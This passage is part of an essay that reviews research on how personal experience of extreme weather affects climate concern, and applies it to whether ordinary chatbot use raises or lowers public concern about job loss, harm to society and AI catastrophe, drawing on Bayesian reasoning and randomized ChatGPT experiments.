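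Prior views can also affect how people respond to an event that nobody disputes. Howe describes a study of Californian ballot measures on climate, which found that the vote in favour was 5 to 6 percentage points higher within 5 km of a recent wildfire. The effect was strongest in Democratic areas and almost absent in Republican ones. The fires and votes are both on record, so misremembering cannot explain the difference. Howe concludes from this and other recent work that extreme weather has so far tended to reinforce the views of people already concerned, and has not won over the unconcerned.

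This need not contradict Myers and colleagues, who found learning among the less engaged, because people who seldom think about climate change differ from those who reject it. Someone in the first group may learn from a drought, while a committed sceptic explains it away.

Severe personal harm may sway sceptics too. Howe cites a study of ten American communities after disasters, in which people who said the event had harmed them personally were more supportive of climate policy, while damage to the neighbourhood made no difference. Norwegians whose own household had flooded were also more concerned about the climate, but those who had only seen flooding nearby were not. National surveys include few such people, and someone who has just lost a house is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire, so the small average effects in these surveys reveal little about the people worst hit.

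People who already agree have little room to become more concerned. In July 2021, floods killed many people in western Germany, above all in the Ahr valley. Climate Matters' *Linking climate and extreme weather*, an article by researchers at the University of Hamburg, describes a study that compared the affected districts with the rest of the country. People in the affected districts were no more supportive of climate policy than people elsewhere in the country, and support did not rise in either group after the flood. This may be because support was already very high.

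### News coverage

The neighbour who blamed the council might have thought differently after reading that climate change had made the flood more likely. Most people cannot work this out for themselves, so the news could be an important part of how weather affects concern.

Peisker, Hoffmann and Muttarak (2026), in *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern*, estimated how large a part news plays in linking extreme weather to concern. They studied 200 regions in 22 European countries from 2014 to 2019, combining temperature records with 12 rounds of the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, and 1.2 million articles from 2,481 online news outlets. They counted people as concerned if they named climate change as one of the two most important issues facing the EU. Like the question about top issues in Jain's poll, this measure misses people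 who are worried but rank other issues higher.

The researchers compared each region with itself at different times in the same year. After four unusually warm weeks, more people were concerned about climate change and national outlets published more about it. An increase of one standard deviation in unusual warmth raised concern by 0.149 standard deviations and national climate coverage by 0.130. Each standard deviation of coverage, in turn, raised concern by 0.171. Multiplying the last two numbers gives 0.022, the part of warmth's effect on concern that runs through national news. This is about 15% of the total effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 31%. The share fell to about 12% when the researchers accounted for other environmental news and Google searches.

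The other 85% may include more than personal experience, because the data leave out television, radio, print and most conversation, any of which could carry news of the weather. The 15% is also uncertain, because the method assumes that nothing else changed both coverage and concern in the same weeks. A government proposal to tax petrol, for example, might change both. Peisker and colleagues calculated that if such influences produced a correlation of just 0.1 between the unexplained parts of coverage and concern, the estimated role of news would fall to zero.

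There is some evidence that national news leads opinion instead of following it. After concern rose in a region, regional outlets published more about climate change, but national outlets did not. Regional coverage had no detectable effect on concern.

How much attention a warm spell gets also depends on what else is happening. Warm weather produced more climate coverage when it coincided with an annual United Nations climate conference. Big sports tournaments reduced climate coverage overall, though they did not clearly change how much coverage responded to warm weather. The news can therefore present one unusually warm month as a story about climate change and an equally unusual one as pleasant weather.

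### Telling people about the link

In *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather*, Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 10,813 adults in India, the United Kingdom and the United States to test whether attribution affects concern. One group read about cheetahs. A second read a paragraph about the damage and deaths that heatwaves and floods cause, with no mention of climate change. Four more groups read the same paragraph plus a sentence in which scientists stated that climate change had made either heatwaves or floods at least three times more likely in 2023. Two of these groups saw the figure as "200% more likely", which means the same thing.

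Before reading anything, 65% of participants already believed that climate change had made extreme weather in 2023 a lot or extremely more likely. The messages with the added sentence raised this share by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with reading about cheetahs. Giving the figure as a multiple or a percentage made no clear difference. A sentence about heatwaves also strengthened participants' belief that climate change had made floods more likely, so participants seem to have taken it as information about weather in general.

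The largest effect on this belief was 0.14 standard deviations. The paragraph that never mentioned climate change had an effect of 0.06, which suggests that many people who read about disasters link them to climate change without being prompted.

The messages had smaller effects on outcomes less closely related to their content. Worry about climate change rose by at most 0.06 standard deviations, and support for government action by 0.03, mostly among British participants. Only 3.2% of people clicked a link to learn more about extreme weather in their region, and the messages did not change this rate.

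So attribution appears to raise concern. Worry rose only slightly, partly because a single sentence barely changed attribution. If the heatwave message affected worry only by changing attribution, a change of one standard deviation in attribution would raise worry by about 0.4, which is substantial. That is a strong assumption, and participants answered within minutes of reading, so some may have repeated what they had just read.

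People who had doubted the link responded most. One of the heatwave messages moved them by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for people who already strongly believed in the link. Howe found nearly the opposite for the weather itself. This may be because a flood comes without an explanation, so sceptics can supply their own, whereas the message included one.

Thomas-Walters and colleagues expected the messages to work better on people who had recently been through a heatwave or flood. They did not, and one message worked better on people without that experience. Fewer of the people with recent experience were left to persuade, because 81% of them already thought climate change had made extreme weather much more likely, compared with 46% of the others.

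### Getting used to unusual weather

People have to notice that weather is strange before they can attribute it to anything. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied how long people keep noticing unusual temperatures. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts by people in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016, and counted how many posts in each county each week were about the weather. They compared these counts with the county's temperatures over the previous 15 years, measured against what had been normal there in the 1980s.

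People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but the effect wore off if the same kind of weather kept coming back. In cold weeks, temperatures 3°C below the old normal no longer drew extra posts once a county had experienced them at that time of year for more than about five years. The effect of unusual heat in humid places seemed to wear off even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

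People judge the weather against a normal that shifts along with it, which is called a shifting baseline. Moore and colleagues estimate that people base this normal on the weather of two to eight years ago, and especially two to four years ago. If a town warms by 0.5°C every decade, this summer is 1.5°C warmer than those of 30 years ago, but only about 0.2°C warmer than those of four years ago, a difference hardly anyone would notice. The researchers applied their estimate to projections of a century with very high emissions, and found that Americans would still experience about a quarter of years as cooler than they expected.

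Americans stopped mentioning unusual temperatures, but still felt worse during them. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather, and it remained lower during unusual cold and humid heat even after five to ten years of such conditions. These Americans differed from Weber's doctors, who had seen that nothing went wrong.

Posts on Twitter measure what people find worth remarking on rather than their concern about climate change. In a first check, Moore and colleagues found that differences between counties in belief in climate change were related to recent temperatures relative to the shifting baseline, but they say this needs more work. They also expect people to find it harder to get used to storms, fires and floods than to a change in average temperature. Still, a baseline that shifts within a few years would help explain why Sansone found a rise in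 concern just after a hot spell but no lasting gain among people who had been through many hot spells.

### Conditions to check for AI

This evidence suggests several conditions that make it more likely that weather will raise concern. Researchers can look for the same conditions when they study people who use chatbots:

1. **The event stands out from recent experience.** Researchers could ask users whether a chatbot has done something they did not expect, and when. Chatbots change much faster than the climate, so users may get used to new abilities within months.

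2. **It harms the person directly.** A ruined kitchen seems to affect people more than a flooded street nearby. The equivalent for AI would be a loss of money, work or reputation, which researchers should record separately from merely seeing a chatbot make a mistake.

3. **The person connects it to the larger risk.** The evidence for this condition is the best, because it includes a randomized experiment. Attribution works a little differently for AI, though. Flood victims have to decide whether climate change was involved, while chatbot users know that they are using AI and have to decide whether what it did is a sign of anything worse. If a chatbot invents a quotation, one user will see a fault in a product and another will see that companies cannot fully control what they build. For job loss the question is more like the one about floods, since an employee may not know whether AI was behind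 a layoff.

4. **The person's views are not already settled.** Researchers need to measure concern before people start using a chatbot, and to report the results separately for people who began with strong views. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, so many people may still be open to learning from experience.

5. **News or other people supply an explanation.** Someone who starts using a chatbot may also start reading about AI. Unless a study records both, it could mistake the effect of the headlines for an effect of use.

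6. **Researchers ask soon afterwards.** The effects of hot spells on opinion faded within about a month. A yearly survey could miss a similar reaction to an alarming chatbot session, and would be better at detecting the slower effects of ordinary use.

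## What an ordinary chatbot session can show about AI risk

An ordinary chatbot session doesn't expose people to the harms that make them worry about AI, such as lost jobs, faked election news or an uncontrollable machine. The argument from climate to AI assumes that it does. People open ChatGPT because they want something, and they usually get it. By contrast, nobody chooses a flood, and a ruined house is part of what people fear from climate change.

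A chatbot session might be more like filling a car with petrol than living through extreme weather. Burning petrol helps cause global warming, but many drivers choose to buy it every week because it is useful, and nothing bad happens at the pump. There is little reason to expect filling up to make them more afraid of floods.

The contrast with a flood is weaker for some users. A translator who watches a chatbot translate a contract in ten seconds has seen a technology that might take their work, even if they haven't lost any yet. Some people also use AI because their employers require it. And people use chatbots for more than practical tasks. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of 2,002 adults, compares five types of activity, ranging from tasks such as generating text and planning projects to emotional support, companionship and roleplay. Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot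 for company might suffer harm in sessions they enjoy, without becoming more worried about AI.

### How much one session should change someone's mind

A session can tell people something about a risk without harming them. To see how much, imagine a user who ignores mood and habit and treats each session purely as evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the amount by which this user should change their mind. It is simplest to state in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

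new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of this evidence if AI will prove dangerous, divided by its probability if AI will not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a chatbot then helps them write a good letter. A helpful session is 98% likely if AI will cause a catastrophe, since a dangerous technology can still write letters, and 99% likely if it will not. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of 98/99, or about 0.99, lowers the user's estimate from 10% to about 9.9%.

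Suppose the chatbot does something the user thought no machine could do, and that this is twice as likely if AI will prove dangerous as if it won't. The user's odds of danger double to 2 to 9, a risk of about 18%. The user should learn far more from the surprise than from the letter, but would still tell a pollster that a catastrophe was unlikely.

If people's estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a study would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the average estimate from 10% to 18%. It would need more than 600,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 9.9%.

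The surprise is evidence of danger only if it is more likely in the dangerous case than in the safe one. A user might reasonably think that engineers are equally likely to build astonishing machines whether or not they can control them. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the risk stays at 10%. Two people could watch the same demonstration and disagree about the ratio without either making an arithmetic error.

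A single session can also move a person's estimates of two parts of a risk in opposite directions. For AI to cause a catastrophe, it has to become very powerful and then do great harm. Someone who gives the first a 20% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first happens, puts the total risk at 10%. An impressive and well-behaved chatbot might raise the first figure to 30% and lower the second to 40%, which makes the total 12%. This person now trusts AI more but also thinks a catastrophe is slightly more likely, so researchers who measured only trust would wrongly infer that the person's estimate of the risk had fallen.

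A helpful session can be strong evidence that the user's job is at risk. Suppose the translator put the chance of losing most of their work at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. An excellent translation that is 80% likely if they will lose the work and 20% likely if they won't has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the chance to 50%. The same translation should barely affect the translator's view of the risk of human extinction.

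Harm to society is harder to judge from a session. Users can see how quickly a chatbot writes a convincing fake review, but not how many fake reviews are in circulation or whether anyone believes them. They also can't see how companies build the system. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 people in the United States, found gaps in awareness which suggest that people can use generative AI competently without knowing about potentially harmful ways developers make it.

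### Why a thousand good sessions do not count a thousand times

If one good session lowers a 10% risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, it multiplies the odds by about 98/99. Repeating that update a thousand times would lower the risk to about 1 in 230,000, but a thousand good emails from a chatbot don't justify that much confidence.

The multiplication is valid only if the sessions are independent both when we assume that AI will prove dangerous and when we assume that it won't. They aren't independent, because the user keeps asking the same model for the same sort of thing. Someone who has received 999 good emails has strong reason to expect the next one to be good. After the first few, another good email is almost certain under either assumption, so its likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1.

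In the extreme case, a company either makes its chatbot reliable at writing emails or does not. Suppose the 98% and 99% are the chances that it succeeds. A thousand good emails are then as likely as one, so the risk stays at 9.9%. Someone who got good emails from ten chatbots whose reliability was independent could apply the same update ten times, lowering the risk to about 9.1%. Real chatbots are not fully independent, because companies learn from each other and train their models in similar ways, so trying ten would lower the risk by less.

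If five surprising abilities all arrive with one new model, the user mostly learns that this model is better than they thought. Treating the abilities as independent evidence would overstate the risk, raising the estimate from 10% to 78%.

Good sessions are also weak evidence about catastrophe because people who expect one mostly expect it from more capable systems that act with less supervision. They also expect today's chatbots to be helpful, because companies want to sell them. On that view, a good email is just as likely whether or not AI will prove dangerous, so even the fall to 9.9% is too large.

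### Rare failures and clean records

Hardly anyone reasons about chatbots this way. Like Weber's doctors, most users are probably reassured by a long run of uneventful cases.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, ran an experiment much like the card game that Weber describes. Half of the 100 students, all in Israel, read the odds before choosing between two options for real money. The others learned what the options paid by pressing two buttons as often as they liked. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, a gamble that is slightly worse because it loses 3.2 points on average. The gamble was chosen by 36% of the students who read the odds and 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

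The students who pressed buttons did so a median of 15 times per problem, across both options. Samples this small are more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times, with a 10% chance of the rare event on each draw. The average is two rare events per person. Of the 1,000 people, 392 see the event once or never, 285 see it twice, and 323 see it more often. Across the six problems in the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied.

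If a fraction p of chatbot sessions go badly wrong, independently of one another, the chance of seeing no bad ones in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. Suppose 1 session in 5,000 goes badly wrong, for instance because the chatbot gives medical advice that injures someone. A person who has had 1,000 sessions, or about a year of three a day, has an 82% chance of having avoided seeing one. After 5,000 sessions, the chance is still 37%.

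Bad sessions probably aren't independent. They may cluster among people who ask for medical advice or confide in a chatbot for hours, which would leave more than 82% of users without a bad session. If a million people each had 1,000 sessions, there would still be about 200,000 bad ones. Most users would hear about them from the news, if at all, while their own experience would suggest that chatbots are safe.

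It is less clear whether people also give too little weight to rare events that they *have* seen. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) describe an objection by Fox and Hadar, who argued that small samples explain the underweighting because people draw sensible conclusions from samples that happen to include too few rare events. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events more than small samples can explain.

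The original data for the gamble described above fit Fox and Hadar's account fairly well. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, 6 (46%) took it, not far above the 36% among students who read the odds, though the numbers are tiny. Recency also mattered, since the second half of each student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A user who had one frightening session two years ago may therefore behave much like someone who never had one.

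The disagreement matters for AI because the remedies differ. Telling users the true failure rate should correct their view if small samples are the whole problem, but it may not help much if people discount rare failures anyway.

Telling people about rare disasters can backfire. In an experiment described by UNSW (2015), people chose over 400 rounds which of three simulated villages to live in. One village was safe but earned them few points. The other two earned them more but occasionally had a disaster, in 10 rounds out of 100 in one and 1 in 100 in the other. Information about the disasters could make people more willing to live in the riskier villages. This may be because regular news about a rare disaster is mostly news that nothing has happened. Reports on chatbot failures could have the same effect. A failure rate of one session in 5,000 sounds reassuring, although it would mean 200,000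 bad sessions in a billion.

The size of a failure also matters. *The day after the disaster*, by Liang, Rakow and colleagues, combined seven experiments of this kind, with 841 participants. People were quicker to abandon a region after one large disaster than after repeated small ones, even when the overall risk was the same. If AI is similar, a long series of invented quotations and wrong dates would alarm users less than a single disaster that did as much harm in total.

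All these experiments measure choices, but surveys about AI mostly ask for judgments, and the two can differ. Sambrook and colleagues describe an experiment in which people overestimated how often a rare event occurred but acted as if it hardly mattered. A chatbot user might likewise stop checking answers but still tell a pollster that AI often makes things up. Researchers who relied on surveys would then miss most of the normalization.

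No AI catastrophe has happened, so no chatbot user has experienced one. That would be true whether the risk of catastrophe was 1% or 50%.

### Familiarity, dread and usefulness

Some dangers frighten people much more than their death tolls would predict. The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) is a classic account of why. Weber reproduces Slovic's map of 81 hazards, which places them along two dimensions based on people's ratings. The first is dread, which is high when people feel they can't control their exposure and the result could be catastrophic, as with nuclear weapons or reactor accidents. The second is how unknown the risk is, which is high when the hazard is new, or when people could be exposed to it and harmed without noticing, as with radiation.

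Using a chatbot probably makes AI seem less unknown, because it is no longer new to the user, who has some idea of what it does and where it goes wrong. There is less reason to expect use to reduce dread, because a user can end a session but can't opt out of AI's effects on the labour market or on other people. So if Slovic's two dimensions apply to AI, people could become relaxed about chatbots while dreading AI as much as before.

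Slovic's approach to risk perception may not apply neatly to AI, because it works best for things that people already think of as dangerous. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, which uses this approach to study when people want AI involved in a task, cautions that people may not see AI as a hazard at all.

Familiarity may also matter less than it seems. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed ratings that Slovic and others had collected from 175 participants in the late 1970s. They used 84 of the 90 hazards rated, which ranged from hair dye and bicycles to nuclear power. When familiarity was considered alone, a hazard that was one standard deviation more familiar scored 0.42 standard deviations lower on dread. After accounting for other characteristics, such as benefits and the threat to future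 generations, this difference fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. Whether people choose to expose themselves to a hazard also stopped predicting dread. This suggests that choice may not be the most important difference between a chatbot session and a flood.

Hazards that people enjoyed more, or found more stimulating, still scored lower on both dread and perceived risk. The link with perceived risk was much stronger for technologies than for other products and activities. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that people find it hard to separate harm from benefit, so their risk ratings partly reflect whether they think the hazard leaves them better off.

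If so, someone who used a chatbot for months without getting much out of it would feel no safer. Survey answers would also be harder to interpret. A user who rates AI as less risky than last year may think harm has become less likely, or may simply like AI more. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking users to estimate the probability of harm as well as give a general risk rating.

Gregory and Mendelsohn compared hazards with each other, using ratings averaged across all participants. They did not compare people who enjoy a technology with people who don't, or follow anyone who took up a new one. People in the 1970s may have rated bicycles as safer than nuclear power for many reasons besides enjoying cycling.

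Research on product warnings gives a better reason to expect familiarity to have some effect. According to Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, one of the most consistent findings in this field is that people who are more familiar with a product are less likely to notice, read, remember or follow its warnings. A regular user may therefore stop seeing the reminder to check a chatbot's answers. But Conzola also notes that how familiar people feel with a product is not closely related to how much they have used it. Many people who have never opened ChatGPT have heard about it for years and may feel they know it well. If feeling familiar is what reassures people, users and non-users may differ less in concern than their experience would suggest.

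Some evidence suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't by itself make the public as a whole view it more favorably. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans' views of AI science and AI scientists did not significantly improve from 2024 to 2025, although AI became more common in everyday life. Their main complaint was that AI science causes unintended consequences. But a year is a short time, and people can distrust AI scientists while feeling safe with a chatbot.

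### Keeping private experience apart from public questions

People may not apply what happens in their own sessions to AI in general, though alarm and normalization both assume that they do. Political scientists have found that people often see little connection between events in their own lives and the state of the country. Someone who loses their job, for example, may blame their boss or bad luck and think no worse of the national economy.

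Mutz (1994), in *Contextualizing Personal Experience*, studied when people connect their own experience to national conditions. The study combined a national survey with data on news coverage from late in Ronald Reagan's second term as US president. People drew more on their own experience in judging national unemployment when the news covered unemployment heavily. Exposure to this news also seemed to strengthen the effect of personal experience on how people rated Reagan's performance. News coverage can apparently help people see their own experience as part of a wider problem.

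Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may have even less reason to connect that experience to AI's effect on society, since planning meals doesn't resemble a public problem. When asked whether AI will be good for society, they may think of what they have read or what their party thinks rather than their own use. News coverage of AI could change this, as coverage of unemployment did, but it would also affect people who had never used a chatbot. A researcher looking for Mutz's pattern would therefore need to check whether the difference in concern between users and non-users grows when AI is in the news. Higher concern in both groups would only show that people respond to headlines.

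If a user's estimate of catastrophic risk does not change after a hundred chatbot recipes, the user may be failing to generalize from experience, or may have correctly judged that recipes have little to do with that risk. The unchanged estimate alone does not show which. The translator's case is a better test of whether people generalize. If a chatbot can do most of one translator's work, that is evidence about other translators' jobs too, so a translator who worried about their own job but saw no threat to the profession would be failing to generalize.

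### What each account predicts

Alarm, normalization and no transfer make different predictions for the three kinds of AI risk:

| Concern about | Alarm | Normalization | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing one's job | Rises, most of all when the chatbot does the user's own tasks well | Falls as the chatbot comes to seem like a tool that needs a person to run it | Can rise or fall, because one's own job is a private matter |
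| Harm to society | Rises as users see how easily AI can produce fakes or do other people's work | Falls as useful, harmless sessions accumulate | Does not change with use |
| Catastrophe | Rises after the chatbot shows abilities the user did not expect | Falls slightly, as part of a general feeling that AI is safe | Does not change with use |

Ordinary chatbot use, without a shocking failure or a startling new ability, should cause little alarm about society or catastrophe. But an ordinary session can make people worry about their own jobs because it went well. The best guess from the reasoning and experiments above is that use makes some people more worried about their own work, makes many feel safer with chatbots, and barely changes concern about extinction. A large fall in concern about extinction among regular users would be surprising, and would suggest that they are treating their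 own good sessions as much stronger evidence about that risk than they are.

Chatbot use could change people's concern about AI even if the average effect were zero, because some users might become more alarmed and others more relaxed by the same amount. Researchers could check this by comparing the spread of answers, as well as the average, between users and similar people who don't use chatbots. If use moves people in both directions, users' answers should usually be more spread out.

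Some evidence suggests that reading about one kind of AI risk does not reduce concern about another, whereas Argentine farmers worried less about politics once they worried more about the climate. The University of Zurich describes three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants were more concerned about immediate risks such as job loss and discrimination than about threats to humanity, and their concern about present problems remained high even after they read dramatic warnings about the future.

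Those participants read about AI but did not use it, and the warnings were about catastrophe. The experiments therefore don't show whether using a chatbot can make people worry so much about their own jobs that they worry less about extinction.

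## Experiments that assigned people to use AI or be managed by it

In a handful of experiments since 2023, researchers have randomly assigned people to use AI, so self-selection can't explain a difference between the groups. People who used ChatGPT for half an hour or less had a better opinion of AI afterward. In one experiment they also became more worried about work, but both changes were gone when the researchers asked again two weeks later.

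### Half an hour with ChatGPT

The most relevant experiment is in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). In July 2023, the polling company YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who already had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, picked at random, to use ChatGPT on three work tasks, and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it. Participants improved an email about a dispute at work, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated text. The survey took a median of 28 minutes, and the best tenth of each group earned a bonus.

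Everyone then answered questions about AI. The ChatGPT group was 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some forms of AI. It was 5 to 8 points more likely to agree that people like them would benefit and that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. It was no more likely to expect to lose a job within five years to either a machine or a person with better technological skills.

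Before collecting data, Haslberger and colleagues registered the opposite predictions, that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI. So they are unlikely to have adjusted the analysis to get the answer they wanted. But they did not register their explanation for the results, and the experiment doesn't test it.

With groups this size, the margin of error is about 6 points in either direction if roughly half of people agree with a statement, so the true fall could be close to zero or as large as 16 points. The estimated fall is between 0.14 and 0.20 standard deviations. Xia and colleagues found an average correlation between climate experience and climate opinion equivalent to about 0.2 standard deviations. Half an hour of ordinary use therefore seems to have lowered concern about AI, at least temporarily, by nearly as much as experience of unusual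 weather raises concern about the climate.

One improved email is almost no evidence about whether AI threatens humanity, so it hardly justifies the fall in the share of people who see such a threat. But responses to all four general statements shifted in AI's favour by similar amounts, and the great majority of users had found ChatGPT useful. This fits Gregory and Mendelsohn's suggestion that people rate a technology's risks partly by whether they think it leaves them better off.

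It is also unclear how far anyone's estimate of the danger moved, because the researchers reduced a five-point scale to two categories, people who agreed and everyone else. Someone who went from mild agreement to the midpoint counts the same as someone who stopped believing in the danger altogether.

Part of the difference may come from the comparison group. Those 537 people spent half an hour on demanding tasks and were told not to use a tool they had an account for. That may have irritated them, or made using AI seem like cheating. A third group doing the tasks without any mention of AI would have shown whether using ChatGPT raised people's opinion of AI or the ban lowered it.

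### Fewer limits, more retraining

The users wanted fewer limits on AI but wanted the government to do more in other ways. The published version of *Rage against the machine?* (2025) reports stronger support for "activating" social policy, or helping people find or keep work instead of paying them benefits. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), a summary of the study, mentions job guarantees and programmes to help workers adapt or retrain.

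The ChatGPT users were no more afraid for their jobs, so this result doesn't fit the explanation most research on automation would give, that people who think a machine may take their job want insurance against losing it. Haslberger and colleagues argue that the users' motives were *sociotropic*, meaning concerned with society as a whole. On this account, users saw what ChatGPT could do, expected to be fine themselves, and wanted help for people who would not be.

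That may be right, but the survey's questions about job loss covered only the respondent's own job. The researchers inferred concern about other workers from support for the policies, so that concern isn't independent evidence of why people supported them. Someone who has just found ChatGPT useful might want the government to pay for training so that more people can use it. Enthusiasm explains support for a job guarantee less well. Asking users how many *other* people they expect to lose work would help separate the two explanations, and would also measure a worry about harm to society that this experiment left out.

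### Whose jobs seem at risk

The effect on job fears varied between groups. Among participants without a university degree, 14% of those who used ChatGPT thought they were likely to lose their job because they lacked technological skills or someone else had better ones, compared with 6% of those who worked alone. Among graduates, the figure was 8% with ChatGPT and 11% without, a difference that could easily be chance. It was 7% with ChatGPT and 13% without among women, and 10% with and 8% without among men. ChatGPT users in these groups were no more likely to expect a machine to replace them directly.

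The rise among people without degrees is statistically significant, but the researchers compared several groups on several questions, and some of those comparisons will look significant by chance. These percentages also represent small numbers of people. Even for the whole sample, when about one person in ten expects to lose their job, the margin of error is nearly 4 points. ChatGPT could have raised that share from 10% to 13%, an increase of almost a third, without the experiment detecting it.

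People whose jobs involve a lot of writing did become more worried in an experiment six months earlier. In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including managers, marketers, grant writers and data analysts (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and could use it on the second. The others signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had to register for something.

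ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, cut the average time for this work by 40%. It also raised quality by 18%, as rated by professionals in the same occupations who didn't know how each text was written. Most people who used ChatGPT handed in its text with light changes or none. Two thirds of the group had never used it before, so they were seeing for the first time how quickly a machine could do part of their job.

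People in the ChatGPT group became more worried about AI replacing workers in their occupation, by 0.27 standard deviations, and more excited about AI making those workers more productive, by 0.38. Their general optimism about future AI rose by 0.21. Some people in that group didn't use ChatGPT and some in the other group did, so the effect of actually using it was probably larger, around 0.4 standard deviations for worry. If Noy and Zhang had asked only about general optimism, they would have concluded that ChatGPT reassured people.

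Noy and Zhang asked people how worried they were about others in their occupation, while Haslberger and colleagues asked people how likely they were to lose their own job. In Quinnipiac's poll, far more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than feared for their own, so a grant writer could easily become more pessimistic about grant writers in general and still expect to keep working as one.

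Noy and Zhang also matched each task to the professional's occupation, whereas everyone in the British experiment got the same three tasks. It seems plausible that people worry about work mainly when a chatbot does their own tasks well. If so, the professionals had more reason to worry. Researchers could test this by giving some people tasks from their own job and others tasks from a different job.

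Novelty could also explain the difference, since everyone in the British sample had a ChatGPT account. But 23% said they never used it, and only 30% used it at least weekly. The results were similar when Haslberger and colleagues excluded the frequent users. This is some evidence against the novelty explanation, though having an account in July 2023 suggests more interest in AI than most people had.

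### Two weeks later

Noy and Zhang surveyed their participants again after two weeks and after two months. The differences in worry, excitement and optimism had disappeared by the two-week survey, which 92% of participants answered. The effects of hot spells on climate opinion fade over a similar period. One possible explanation is that people were briefly startled and then calmed down.

Noy and Zhang mention another explanation in a note. ChatGPT was becoming famous in those weeks, and people in the comparison group may have become just as worried and excited by trying it or hearing about it. By the two-week survey, 18% of the comparison group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 34% of the group that the experiment had introduced to it. If using ChatGPT raised a person's worry by 0.4 standard deviations for as long as they used it, this 16-point gap in use would produce a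 difference of only about 0.06 standard deviations between the groups, far too small to detect in a sample of around 400.

Knowing whether worry fell in the first group or rose in the second would help decide between these explanations, but the difference between the groups can't show which happened. The same problem will affect any long experiment that gives people access to a popular product, because nobody can stop the comparison group from trying it.

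People in the British survey answered questions only immediately after the tasks. If their warmer view of AI lasted no longer than the reactions of Noy and Zhang's professionals, most of it would have faded by August. But repeated use could renew the effect, so a daily user might stay reassured for years even if the effect of each use wears off in a week. Neither experiment can rule this out.

### An algorithm as the boss

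People also encounter AI when others use it to make decisions about them. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, who tested whether working for an algorithm changes people's views on using AI in government.

In February 2023, Margalit and Raviv surveyed American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They asked whether a predictive algorithm should replace human officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and who gets food stamps. They then offered two more tasks. One paid $1 for sorting short texts. The other paid $3 for rating comments, and they described it as suiting people who see the bigger picture.

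Three days later, workers could click a link to find out which task they had been given. Some read that a member of the hiring team had assessed them, and others that an algorithm had. Margalit and Raviv had actually chosen both the task and the supposed decision-maker at random, and the work was the same whichever task people thought they were doing. The final survey came four to seven days later and appeared to be from a different employer, so that workers would be less likely to connect it with the job. Of the 2,375 workers invited to do the task, 1,502 completed this survey.

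Support for algorithms in government was the same whether people thought a human or an algorithm had assigned their work. Getting the worse-paid task from an algorithm made no difference either. The researchers had also asked right after the task and found no effect, so the later result was not due to an effect wearing off.

Most workers who had an algorithm as a boss noticed it. Of these workers, 73% correctly remembered having one, while only 10% of the others thought they had. People assigned by an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, and there was weaker evidence that they made more mistakes. However, they didn't change their minds about algorithms in general.

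This is roughly what Mutz's research would predict, since people often don't connect their own experiences with public questions unless something prompts them to. It may also have been sensible, because a worker who loses $2 to an algorithm on a website learns very little about whether a different algorithm should decide on parole. A question about algorithms in hiring would be a fairer test of whether people generalize at all.

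The experiment has two larger limitations for the comparison with extreme weather. The workers only got a message saying that an AI had made a decision, so they didn't see what AI can do, as they would in a chatbot session. The survey also measured support for a policy instead of concern. Someone might become more afraid of algorithmic bosses and still think an algorithm should choose where to put street lights, which was one of the decisions in the survey.

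### Reading about AI

The workers' task contained a second experiment. Each worker read eight comments and rated how positive or negative they were. Some read comments about fashion, while others read expert predictions about AI and were randomly assigned a set in which either seven of the eight were hopeful or seven were critical. One hopeful comment was about AI making more consistent judgments than tired or emotional humans, and one critical comment warned of racial discrimination.

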